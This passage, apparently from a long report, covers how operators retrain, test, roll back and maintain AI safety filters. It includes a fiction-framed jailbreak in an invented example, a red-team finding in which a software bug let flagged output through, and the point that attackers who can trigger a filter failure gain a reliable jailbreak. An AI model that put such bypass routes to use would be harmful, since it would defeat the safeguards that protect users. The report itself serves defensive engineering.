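Each round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's earlier manual process. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language that the models writing the training data handle poorly. The test data for the six threats came mostly from the company's own traffic, but the final filter also scored between 92 and 97 on jailbreaks reproduced from published research.

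Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard. It did fairly well on four of the threats, with F1 between 86 and 95, but scored only 18.8 on false claims about territory and 70.1 on misinformation about physical harm. Its detector did not flag these texts as unusual, so they never triggered an update.

### Filters that write out their reasoning

According to *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026), the training data for a filter that writes out its reasoning usually includes an explanation for each label. A policy change can make some of those explanations wrong. Na claims that an operator must regenerate the explanations for the whole training set after every policy change. That would make such a filter more expensive to retrain than one that learns only labels.

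Na does not measure this burden, and the claim may be too strong. A ban on lock-picking instructions would not change the explanation of why a bomb recipe is harmful. Sangfor's filter also learns from written justifications, which a language model writes during a data-generation stage that takes about five hours. The better argument for leaving out written justifications is that they may not help. The same base model had an F1 of 81.35% when Na trained it with written reasoning and 81.42% without.

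### How overall accuracy can hide a regression

Training a filter on new examples changes weights that it also uses to detect older kinds of harm. The filter can therefore lose an ability it had before, which is known as forgetting. Any drop in performance from the previous version, whatever the cause, is called a regression.

Suppose the operator of the invented service retrains its filter to catch the new jailbreak, which hides harmful requests in fiction. To limit false alarms, the operator adds many harmless stories to the training data, including some about unhappy characters. The new filter then gives lower scores to exchanges in which a user presents their own plans for self-harm as a story. The operator tests the old and new filters on 2,000 labelled exchanges.

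| | Test exchanges | Old filter correct | New filter correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| New jailbreak | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| Self-harm | 60 | 54 | 36 |
| Other harm | 640 | 576 | 576 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 999 | 999 |
| Overall accuracy | | 83% | 94% |

Overall recall has risen from 66% to 88% and overall accuracy by 11 points, but recall on self-harm has fallen from 90% to 60%. An operator that checked only the overall figures would miss this drop and release the new filter.

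Sangfor reported a milder regression. After the gambling round, the filter's F1 on a public OpenAI moderation benchmark fell from 77.8 to 73.8, although most of the other benchmark scores improved. The next version recovered most of the loss.

Wrong labels can also cause a regression, especially if they are concentrated in one category. Na's small filter lost less than 1 point of F1 when a random 10% of its training labels were wrong. In *A Classifier That Teaches Itself*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) gave wrong labels to 60% of the business articles in a news collection, and the classifier's F1 for that category fell from 0.609 to 0.345. An AI judge that misunderstands one rule in a safety policy would make similarly concentrated errors.

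### Frozen test sets and release gates

An operator can detect regressions by keeping a frozen test set of labelled examples that are never used for training. Răduță and colleagues, who work for a software company that classifies business documents, use a gate that rejects a new classifier if its F1 falls on any class they list as critical or if its results on the frozen set get worse. In their experiment, the gate accepted two classifiers that had improved and rejected the one with the wrong labels. That regression was very large, so the test doesn't show how well the gate would detect a small one.

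A small regression is hard to distinguish from chance, especially in a category with only 60 test exchanges. If the gate allowed no regression, a new filter exactly as good as the old one would fail on a given category almost half the time.

A looser limit lets losses accumulate. Sangfor's gate compares each version with the one before it, so a category could lose 5 points in every round and be 25 points worse after five. In practice, none of the six threats had lost more than 0.6 points by the end. An operator can prevent gradual decline by also comparing each version with the best earlier result.

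The examples in a frozen test set should stay out of training permanently, but their labels may have to change. After the ban on lock-picking instructions, a test set with the old labels would count a new filter's correct blocks as errors. The set also needs new examples as new threats appear, or it will measure only how well the filter handles old ones.

### Trial runs and rollback

A filter that passes these tests can still behave unexpectedly on real traffic. The operator can run it alongside the current filter for a while, recording its verdicts but enforcing only the current filter's. This is often called shadow mode.

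A trial run makes it much easier to compare two filters, because the operator only has to label the exchanges on which they disagree. Suppose the new filter flags 325 exchanges a day that the old one passes, and 25 of them are harmful. The old filter flags 303 that the new one passes, and 3 of them are harmful. By labelling these 628 exchanges, the operator learns that the new filter catches 22 more harmful exchanges a day with the same number of false alarms. After a week, the operator would have about 20 harmful exchanges that only the old filter caught, and could notice that many of them concern self-harm.

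Like any check based on disagreement, a trial run misses errors that both filters make. It also can't show how attackers will respond, because the new filter isn't blocking anyone yet.

If problems appear after release, the operator can go back to the old filter. This is simple when each version is a separate model, as at Sangfor. A filter that updates itself after individual prompts, like AdaptiveGuard, is harder to restore unless the operator regularly saves copies, because a bad example may have influenced every later update. Attackers could exploit such updates by sending misleading examples, which is one reason Sangfor still has a person confirm each new threat.

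Going back to the old filter also restores its weaknesses, including the one that prompted the repair. The operator has to restore the matching threshold and any corrective probes, because these fit one version of the filter. If the filter is itself a probe and the main model has changed since, the old probe may not work properly unless the operator also restores the old main model.

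## When is retraining worth its cost?

Retraining a filter takes computing, staff time and testing, but an outdated filter misses harmful content and blocks harmless content. An operator can retrain on a fixed schedule, when a monitor raises an alarm, or with each new main model.

### The best fixed interval

Suppose each retraining costs $R$ and makes the filter as good as new. The filter then gets worse at a steady rate, so that the daily cost of its staleness grows by $k$ each day. Over $T$ days, staleness costs about $kT^2/2$. Adding $R$ and dividing by $T$ gives the average daily cost:

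$$C(T) = \frac{R}{T} + \frac{kT}{2}.$$

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The average is lowest where its derivative, $-R/T^2 + k/2$, equals zero, which gives

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2R}{k}}.$$

At this interval $kT^2/2$ equals $R$, so the operator should retrain when the total cost of staleness since the last retraining reaches the cost of retraining again.

If recall at the invented service falls by 0.1 percentage points a day, the number of harmful exchanges the filter misses, out of 100 daily, rises by 0.1 each day. If the operator prices each extra miss at $50, $k$ is $5. With $R$ at $20,000, the best interval is about 89 days. By then, recall has fallen from 90% to about 81%, and the filter has missed about 400 more harmful exchanges than it would have at 90% recall.

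If recall fell ten times as fast, the best interval would shrink by a factor of only about three, to about 28 days, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the rate of decline.

A rough estimate of $k$ is enough. Retraining twice or half as often as the formula recommends raises the average daily cost by only 25%, from $447 to $559. Few operators could measure $k$, because recall would have fallen by only 3 points after a month, and measuring recall even to within 5 points takes more than a million labels.

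The decline of 0.1 points a day is invented. In one measured case, a jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues did not retrain lost about 5 points of recall in nine months, or 0.02 points a day. At that rate the best retraining interval would be about 200 days, or less if attackers adapted to the filter.

### Where the assumptions fail

A filter's recall can also drop suddenly. When the new jailbreak from the earlier examples cuts recall from 90% to 66%, the service has 24 extra misses a day, which cost $1,200 a day at the same price per miss. Retraining at once would pay for itself in 17 days. Under an 89-day schedule, a jailbreak that appeared at a random time would go uncorrected for an average of 45 days and cost about $54,000.

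The cost of harm is even harder to estimate. If one miss in 10,000 causes $10 million of damage, the average cost of a miss rises by $1,000 and the best retraining interval shortens to about 20 days. But there is a 96% chance that none of the 400 extra misses in an 89-day interval would cause such damage, so an operator that estimated the cost from experience would probably leave it out. Some harms are also so serious that an operator may refuse to weigh them against retraining costs.

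The example also leaves out wrongful blocks, which can drive customers away. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), company founder Joseph Perla says his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards interrupted them. If the hypothetical filter also flagged 10 more harmless exchanges each day than the day before, and each one cost 50 cents, $k$ would double.

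Retraining may not restore full accuracy. If each retraining recovered only half of the lost recall, the remaining loss would carry over into the next interval, and the best interval would be shorter. But if part of the loss were permanent, it would do the same harm each day however often the operator retrained, so it would not change the best interval.

| Change to the example | Best interval | Average daily cost |
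|---|---|---|
| None | 89 days | $447 |
| Recall falls ten times as fast | 28 days | $1,414 |
| Retraining costs $2,000 | 28 days | $141 |
| One miss in 10,000 causes $10 million of damage | 20 days | $2,049 |
| False alarms also increase | 63 days | $632 |
| Retraining recovers half of the loss | 52 days | $775 |

More general methods do not assume that a classifier's performance declines steadily. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) proposes an algorithm that compares the cost of retraining with the cost of keeping an outdated model, and uses the result to choose whether to retrain as new data arrives. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) points out that the best schedule also depends on future performance, which the operator has to predict.

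### Schedules compared with alarms

Most of the evidence on when to retrain comes from outside content safety. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) tested a classifier that predicts loan defaults on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. One policy retrained the classifier every year on the previous three years of loans. Another compared each year's loans with recent ones and did nothing if they were similar. After a moderate change, it recalibrated the classifier if the predicted probabilities had become inaccurate, and after a large change, it retrained the classifier.

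The triggered policy retrained once and recalibrated twice in nine years. In the study, a retraining counts as 5 units and a recalibration as 1. The study's total for the triggered policy is 12 units, about 73% less than the 45 for annual retraining. The three updates add up to only 7, so the total probably includes 5 for the initial training. Average AUC was 0.608 with no updates, 0.641 with the triggered policy and 0.661 with annual retraining, so the triggered policy achieved about 62% of the gain from annual retraining.

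These results probably overstate the triggered policy's benefit, because Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds using the same nine years they tested it on. They also didn't test a less frequent schedule, such as retraining every four years. The saving may have come from retraining less often rather than from using the alarm to decide when to retrain.

In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) compared schedules and alarms more fairly by giving both the same budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. In his main experiment, artificial data changed halfway through a stream of 10,000 items, and the classifier stayed fixed between retrainings. One alarm went off when the recent error rate passed a threshold. The other used ADWIN, a statistical test for a difference in error rate between older and newer items. The table shows accuracy after the change began.

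| Policy | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error-rate alarm | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule did best when drift was sudden or gradual. The alarms did slightly better when old patterns kept returning, but that difference could be due to chance. Dasari also used loan data from LendingClub, the lender in the nine-year study, with artificial drift added. The schedule again came first, at 70.4%, with ADWIN at 69.2% and the error-rate alarm at 66.7%.

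The error-rate alarm did badly because random variation set it off. When a new classifier took effect quickly, the alarm used up its allowed retrainings before the drift began. When each retraining took 520 steps, the alarm couldn't trigger another during that time, and accuracy after sudden drift rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, about the same as with the schedule. An operator could get much the same benefit by setting a minimum wait between retrainings. Dasari's results are therefore stronger evidence against unrestricted alarms than against alarms in general.

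ADWIN had the opposite problem with gradual drift, using only 30% of its budget. It was also unreliable when the class of interest was rare. In preliminary tests on card transactions, 3.5% of which were fraudulent, it used its entire budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 settings. Harmful exchanges at the invented service are 350 times rarer than fraud was in those tests. Both of Dasari's alarms also need a correct label for every item soon after the prediction, and a safety filter doesn't get those labels.

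Results for retraining after a drift alarm are more favourable in malware detection, where attackers also adapt. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) found that retraining only after detected drift gave accuracy comparable to retraining at every interval, which did much better on average than no retraining. Xin and colleagues tested retraining after an alarm for content moderation but did not compare it with retraining on a schedule.

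### What to check before retraining

An alarm does not show that retraining will help. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, propose a system that retrains only when three conditions hold:

- **Drift:** a detector has reported a change and estimated when it began.
- **Labels:** at least 70% of the examples in the planned training window have labels. The window starts at the estimated change, so the new model learns only from recent data.
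- **Loss:** the current model's accuracy has fallen by a set amount, 5 percentage points by default, since before the change.

If the detector reports drift but either of the other conditions fails, the system alerts a person and keeps the current model.

Retraining can't always recover a measured loss in performance. Suppose a software fault cuts off long messages before the filter reads them. Recall falls, but retraining can't restore the missing text. The proposed system therefore also checks for corrupted data. It tries each new model on 20% of traffic, then on all of it, and restores the old model if the new one does worse.

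The label condition would need changing for a safety filter. The default window holds 2,700 items, and at the invented service a random sample of that size would have about a three in four chance of containing no harmful exchanges. The operator should instead count labelled examples of the new harm. The filter catches only 3 of the 30 daily exchanges that use the new jailbreak, so finding 30 examples among flagged exchanges would take about ten days.

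### Why retraining too early can do harm

A filter trained on very few examples can learn a coincidence instead of the attack. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant features, such as a numeral or a question mark, each appear in half of all texts. If they occur independently, about one of them will appear in all of the first 10 examples of a jailbreak by chance. With 30 examples, the chance that any of them does is about one in a million. Examples copied from the same forum post share many more features, so the operator may need more than 30.

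A filter that learned to flag one of these features could wrongly block many people and still miss later versions of the attack. If the drift is gradual, the first examples may differ from later ones, and the operator will soon have to pay for another retraining.

Waiting to retrain has drawbacks too, and Sadeghian and colleagues found no waiting rule that suited all data. They scored each policy by its correct predictions minus a penalty for its actions. Requiring labels for only 50% of the window lowered the score by 6,512 on one stream of sensor data and raised it by 6,708 on another. If the window starts at the change, the new model typically trains on about 30% fewer examples than under the simpler policies.

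In tests on 13 streams of tabular data, the full system never had the highest score when a retraining was counted as no worse than one wrong prediction. Either frequent scheduled retraining or retraining after every alarm did best on each stream. Under the same scoring, removing the trial stage, and with it the option of restoring the old model, improved the system's score on 11 streams, because the trials had rejected many new models that would have been useful.

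When retraining was more expensive, the system beat scheduled retraining, alarm-triggered retraining and no retraining on four streams. The range of retraining costs at which it did so differed between streams, and on one it was equivalent to 237 to 961 wrong predictions per retraining. At the invented service, a retraining costs as much as 400 misses, which is within the range for all four streams. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the study treats misses and false alarms as equally bad and did not test text classifiers.

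### Retraining at each release

A new release is a convenient time to retrain, because the operator knows the date in advance and has to test the filter on the new model anyway. If that testing accounts for $12,000 of the $20,000, retraining at the same time adds only $8,000. But release dates have little to do with how quickly users and attackers change. An external classifier may also work just as well on the new model's answers, and researchers disagree about whether probes need new weights each time. Testing at every release and retraining only after a poor result would avoid unnecessary retraining.

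An operator can combine the three policies. The invented service might retrain every 89 days, retrain sooner if staff confirm a serious new jailbreak, and test the filter at each release. Dasari suggests combining a schedule with extra retraining after alarms, but he didn't test that combination.

### What operators disclose

No operator of a safety filter appears to have published a fixed retraining interval. Anthropic promises in its *Voluntary commitments* to update its classifiers "regularly" based on how people use its models. ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of company policies, records a similar clause that bases updates on monitoring, incident response and rewards for people who report weaknesses. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for new jailbreaks, which suggests that it makes at least some repairs in response to what they find.

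Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, updated its biology filter on 7 August and released Fable 5.1 with new safeguards on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the company now lets users search for software vulnerabilities. These updates followed complaints, policy changes and a release, so their timing is weak evidence of how fast the filters were losing accuracy.

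Sangfor retrains its filter whenever staff confirm a new threat, which happened about once every four days. Each round is mostly automated and probably costs far less than the $20,000 in the example. If a round cost $1,000, the invented service would retrain every 20 days under the formula.

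## What does a filter add to the work of running a system?

A filter has its own data, settings and software, which the operator has to maintain alongside the main model. These parts depend on one another, so a change to one can stop another from working properly.

### What the operator has to maintain

| Item | The work it needs |
|---|---|
| Training data | Adding new kinds of harm and similar harmless text; correcting labels after a policy change |
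| Policy text | Keeping dated versions and noting which one each filter enforces |
| Thresholds | Resetting them when the filter, the traffic or a probe's main model changes |
| Test sets | Keeping them out of training, relabelling old items and adding new ones |
| Serving software | Getting text to the filter and acting on its verdict in time |
| Logs | Recording each score and verdict, with the versions of the filter, threshold and policy |
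| Appeals | Reviewing blocks that users dispute and correcting the mistakes |
| Failure rule | Deciding what happens when the filter returns no verdict |

Suppose a user of the invented service appeals against a block on lock-picking instructions. The operator banned these in March, so whether the block was correct depends on its date. A reviewer can settle the appeal only if the log records which policy applied. If one in twenty of the 1,000 people wrongly flagged each day appealed, and each case took five minutes, reviewers would spend about four hours a day on appeals.

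Faults in the serving software can let harmful text through even when the classifier flags it correctly, and retraining the classifier won't fix them. When Sharma, Tong and colleagues paid outsiders to attack an early version of their filters, one participant seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on all the harmful questions in the test. The output classifier had flagged the answers, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag.

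### How one change affects other parts

Programmers use "technical debt" to mean the future work that a quick solution creates. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argue from experience at Google that machine learning systems build up this debt especially easily. They say learning code may make up at most 5% of a mature system, and most of the rest moves data in and out.

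"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" summarises one cause of maintenance work as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns how to weigh each input from the way its inputs behave together, so a change to one can make the weights on the others wrong. In a chat service, many of these inputs come from other models. If the operator adds a filter that blocks blatant requests, a second filter that reads whole exchanges may lose recall because only the harder cases reach it. The same can happen when the main model starts refusing more requests.

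Sculley and colleagues also describe how one model can be added to correct another. Suppose the invented service's filter scores medical questions 0.2 too high. Instead of retraining it, an engineer adds a small model that recognises medical questions and subtracts 0.2 from their scores. Months later, the operator installs a better filter that scores these questions correctly, but leaves the correction running. The service is now less safe than before, because the correction lowers the score of a harmful question about poisons from 0.9 to 0.7, below the threshold of 0.8.

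If several such corrections build on one another, improving any single model can make the whole system worse. Sculley and colleagues recommend teaching the original model the missing distinction or accepting the burden of a separate model. Sandoval and Topcu use probes to reverse a filter's verdicts. These probes are corrections of this kind, so their procedure requires new probes whenever the operator fine-tunes the filter.

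A filter can also affect the data used to train its replacement. If staff label only flagged exchanges, the next filter learns only from harm the current one already catches. Labelling a random sample of the exchanges that the filter passed reduces this problem.

### When other people rely on the scores

Some of these dependencies are hard to find because nobody has recorded them. For example, another team at the invented service might suspend any account with three scores above 0.95 in a week. The operator then recalibrates the filter and lowers its threshold to match. A text that used to score 0.96 now scores 0.7. The filter blocks the same exchanges as before, but the other team suspends hardly anyone. Sculley and colleagues call such teams "undeclared consumers" and suggest restricting access to a model's output so that its owner knows who uses it.

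Perspective API, the toxicity classifier run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, caused this problem on a large scale. Jigsaw retrained the classifier without offering numbered versions that users could choose to stay on. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the classifier. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training text.

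When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a public benchmark.

The later scores may well have been more accurate. But anyone who compared a new model's score with an older published one could have mistaken a change in the classifier for an improvement in the model. Jigsaw required users to apply for access, but a list of those users may not show which results depend on which version.

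### How the number of tests multiplies

An operator that offers three main models, two safeguard levels and four policy areas has $3 \times 2 \times 4 = 24$ combinations to test. Measuring a recall of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes 139 harmful exchanges, so testing all 24 combinations separately would take 3,336. Adding a second language would double that.

Some combinations can share test data. If the two safeguard levels differ only in their threshold, the operator can score each exchange once and apply both thresholds, which leaves 12 sets of exchanges. A filter that reads only requests gives the same score whichever main model answers, so it needs only four sets, or 556 harmful requests. A probe needs separate tests for each main model.

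According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two safeguard levels, like Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before them. Anthropic therefore has two configurations to test.

The model that answers blocked requests is another part to test. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and it later switched to Opus 5. This kind of switch can change the answers users receive even if the filter and the main model stay the same.

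Filters can also make it harder to test the main model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several outside organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because testers couldn't easily tell which model had answered. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate to another model was 100%.

### Cheaper to run but harder to maintain

The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the main model and raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic had to maintain the two classifiers and their thresholds, the written rules, the system that generated training data from those rules, and a collection of harmless text from contractors.

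Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, beginning with their own version of that pair.

| Design | Computation, relative to the pair | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
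| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The final design needs about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the original pair. Better serving software and newer classifier models also contributed to this reduction. In the third design, updating the second-stage classifier alone cut computation by a factor of three.

The paper compares the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the researchers' own version of the older pair refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The final design refuses slightly more traffic than the two designs before it.

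The evidence that the final design is safer is also limited. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older pair. If the designs were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the final design would occur about 15% of the time. The tests also used different main models, questions and rewards.

The final design has more parts that depend on one another. A probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier. For that traffic, the system combines the two raw scores:

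$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

An update to the main model can therefore affect both stages. Suppose the probe's scores follow a bell curve and an update raises them all by half a standard deviation. With the old threshold, the share of traffic sent to the second stage would rise from 5.5% to about 13.6%, so that stage would need about two and a half times the computing capacity. If the scores fell by the same amount, the share would drop to about 1.8%, and more harmful exchanges might never reach the external classifier. Those that reached it would get a lower final score, because the probe supplies more than half of that score.

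Combining a probe with an external classifier works well partly because the two tend to make different errors. Sculley and colleagues warn that improving one part of such a combination can make the whole system worse. Suppose the system flags an exchange if either filter does. Out of 100 harmful exchanges, each filter misses 20, but only 4 get past both. The operator then replaces the external classifier with one that misses only 12. If the probe also misses 8 of those 12, the system now misses 8 exchanges instead of 4.

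Cunningham and colleagues found in earlier tests that giving the probe and the external classifier equal weight worked almost as well as the best weighting. The weights may therefore need little attention, but operators will need to check the thresholds every time the main model changes.

### When another company runs the filter

An operator can avoid some of this work by using a hosted filter, which another company trains and runs. OpenAI, for example, builds the training data for its moderation model from de-identified real traffic, expert labels and synthetic examples. The operator still has to choose thresholds and decide what to do with the scores, and it gives up control over when the filter changes.

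OpenAI's moderation guide says that the company plans to upgrade the model continuously and that policies based on its scores "may need recalibration over time". *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that Perspective's maintainers have said they cannot announce every update and that scores may change without notice. The paper recommends numbering each version and rescoring a fixed set of texts each time a benchmark adds models.

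Operators could use the same method by sending the same 1,000 stored texts to the hosted filter every week. Because the texts never change, a clear shift in their scores suggests that the filter has changed, rather than the service's traffic.

A provider can also withdraw a filter. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective API will remain active until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another service. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems.

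OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives a second example. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would retire its text-moderation models and recommended a newer model, omni-moderation, as the replacement. That October, it shut down both the numbered version, text-moderation-007, and the one labelled "latest". A numbered version can therefore protect an operator from unannounced changes only until the provider retires it. OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice for most generally available models, unless safety or legal concerns require a faster shutdown.

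Operators that run their own filters can still depend on outside services for other work. OpenAI plans to shut down the original GPT-5-Nano, which Sandoval and Topcu used as their AI judge, on 11 December 2026. If an operator's replacement judge interprets the policy differently, the filter may seem to have drifted when only the judge's labels have changed. From 6 January 2027, OpenAI's existing customers will also be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs. A filter fine-tuned there will keep working until OpenAI retires its base model, but the operator will have to go elsewhere to retrain it.

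Before a hosted filter closes, the operator can save its scores on a large set of texts and later compare them with a replacement's scores. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The scores will help researchers study the old classifier, but nobody will be able to use it to score new text.

### How Uber updates its filters

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber filters the requests its customer-facing AI agents receive and the answers they give. Each agent has written lists of what it may and may not do, and a single language model checks every agent's text against that agent's lists. Uber also tested a fine-tuned classifier, but it did worse on unfamiliar agents and needed retraining when an agent's permitted tasks changed.

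To change the lists, Uber's staff edit a copy rather than the live version. They test the copy on clear-cut cases, attacks and real traffic, excluding the examples that prompted the change. Once a person approves the copy, it gets a trial run in shadow mode and then a limited release. If anything goes wrong, Uber keeps or restores the previous version. Because staff can release new lists without updating the serving software, they can change the rules often with less risk of breaking something else.

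Written rules can interact in unexpected ways. On the researchers' benchmark, a filter with a refined list of permitted tasks was 95.9% accurate and wrongly blocked 3.6% of harmless messages. Adding a list of forbidden tasks helped the filter catch more of the messages it should have blocked, but raised wrongful blocks to 8.2% and lowered accuracy to 94.9%.

Uber's filter must also be fast, because it has to respond before the agent can act or the user can see an answer. Uber aims to complete 90% of checks in under 100 milliseconds. To help meet this target, the system rejects prompts longer than 4,096 tokens without checking their content, which affects 2.1% of traffic.

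Pal and colleagues report that the live system wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and wrongly allows fewer than 2% of those it should block, but they don't give a sample size. The wrongful-block figure presumably excludes most overlong prompts, since few of these are likely to be attacks. A length limit may suit a ride-booking assistant, but not a service where people paste in whole code repositories. The operator of such a service would have to pay for a filter that can handle long text, and handling long text made one of the Gemini probes 22 times as expensive to train.

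### What to do when the filter fails

Uber's rule for overlong prompts is an example of failing closed, which means blocking anything the filter cannot check. The alternative, failing open, lets it through. If an operator has not chosen a rule, its software may do one or the other by default.

OpenAI's moderation service can return an error instead of scores, and the operator's software has to check for this. Unchecked content is harder to notice when someone submits an image without text, because the service still returns a score of 0 for harassment and other categories that it can only check in text. Software that treats this 0 as "safe" will fail open, allowing images that were never checked for those categories. OpenAI also returns its scores only after the main model has finished its answer, so if the operator streams the answer as the model writes it, the user will see any harmful text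 before the scores arrive.

If the invented service's filter stops working for an hour, failing open lets about four harmful answers that the filter would have caught reach users, while failing closed blocks nearly 42,000 harmless exchanges. At the earlier prices of $50 for a miss and 50 cents for a wrongful block, failing open costs about $190 and failing closed about $21,000. Failing closed is cheaper only if an average miss costs more than about $5,500.

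This calculation assumes that attackers don't know about the failure. If they could cause it, or learned of it quickly, they might send a whole day's harmful requests within the hour. Failing closed would then be cheaper if the average miss cost more than about $230. An operator should therefore fail closed when users can trigger the failure themselves, for example with overlong prompts or unusual characters, because failing open would give them a reliable jailbreak.

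The rule can also vary with the subject. An operator might fail open on rude language and closed on biological weapons, although it would need some way to identify the subject while the filter is down. It could instead send all traffic to a less capable model or a simpler backup filter until the main filter works again.

A filter may also fail by blocking nearly everything. Sculley and colleagues recommend setting a limit on how often an automated system can act before it alerts a person. For the invented service, the limit might be five times the usual number of blocks in an hour. The alert should not switch the filter off automatically, because attackers could then disable the filter by flooding it with obviously harmful requests.

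### Does a separate filter simplify upkeep?

In some designs, but not all, a separate filter makes the system easier to maintain because the operator can test, replace or roll back the filter without changing the main model. This is a common reply to these concerns.

| Design | Test without the main model | Replace or roll back separately |
|---|---|---|
| External classifier that reads requests | Yes | Yes, with its own threshold |
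| External classifier that reads exchanges | Only on saved answers, which a successor may not resemble | Yes, with its own threshold |
| Probe | No, because it needs the model's activations | Only to a version that works with the current model |
| Combination of a probe and an external classifier | No | Only after rechecking the thresholds and weights |
| Hosted filter | Yes | The operator can switch providers, but can roll back only if the old version is still available |

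The reply is strongest for external classifiers like those at Sangfor and Uber, if no other system relies on their scores. Such a filter adds regular work, but it saves the operator the larger job of retraining the main model for each new rule.

To be able to roll back, the operator must keep the old filter in working order, which has its own risks. Sculley and colleagues mention Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. An operator could reduce the risk by deleting all but the last few filters it has tested.

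A filter that is independent of the main model also uses more computing power than a probe. Cunningham and colleagues' cascade of two external classifiers would add about 7% to the computing power needed to run the main model, and their cascade with a probe would add about 1%. These estimates assume that their version of the older pair added about 24%, as the 2025 system did. For a large service that rarely changes its main model, the saving from a probe could easily outweigh the work of fitting and testing a new one at each release. A small operator that changes models every few weeks might do better to accept the extra 6% for a filter that it can maintain separately.
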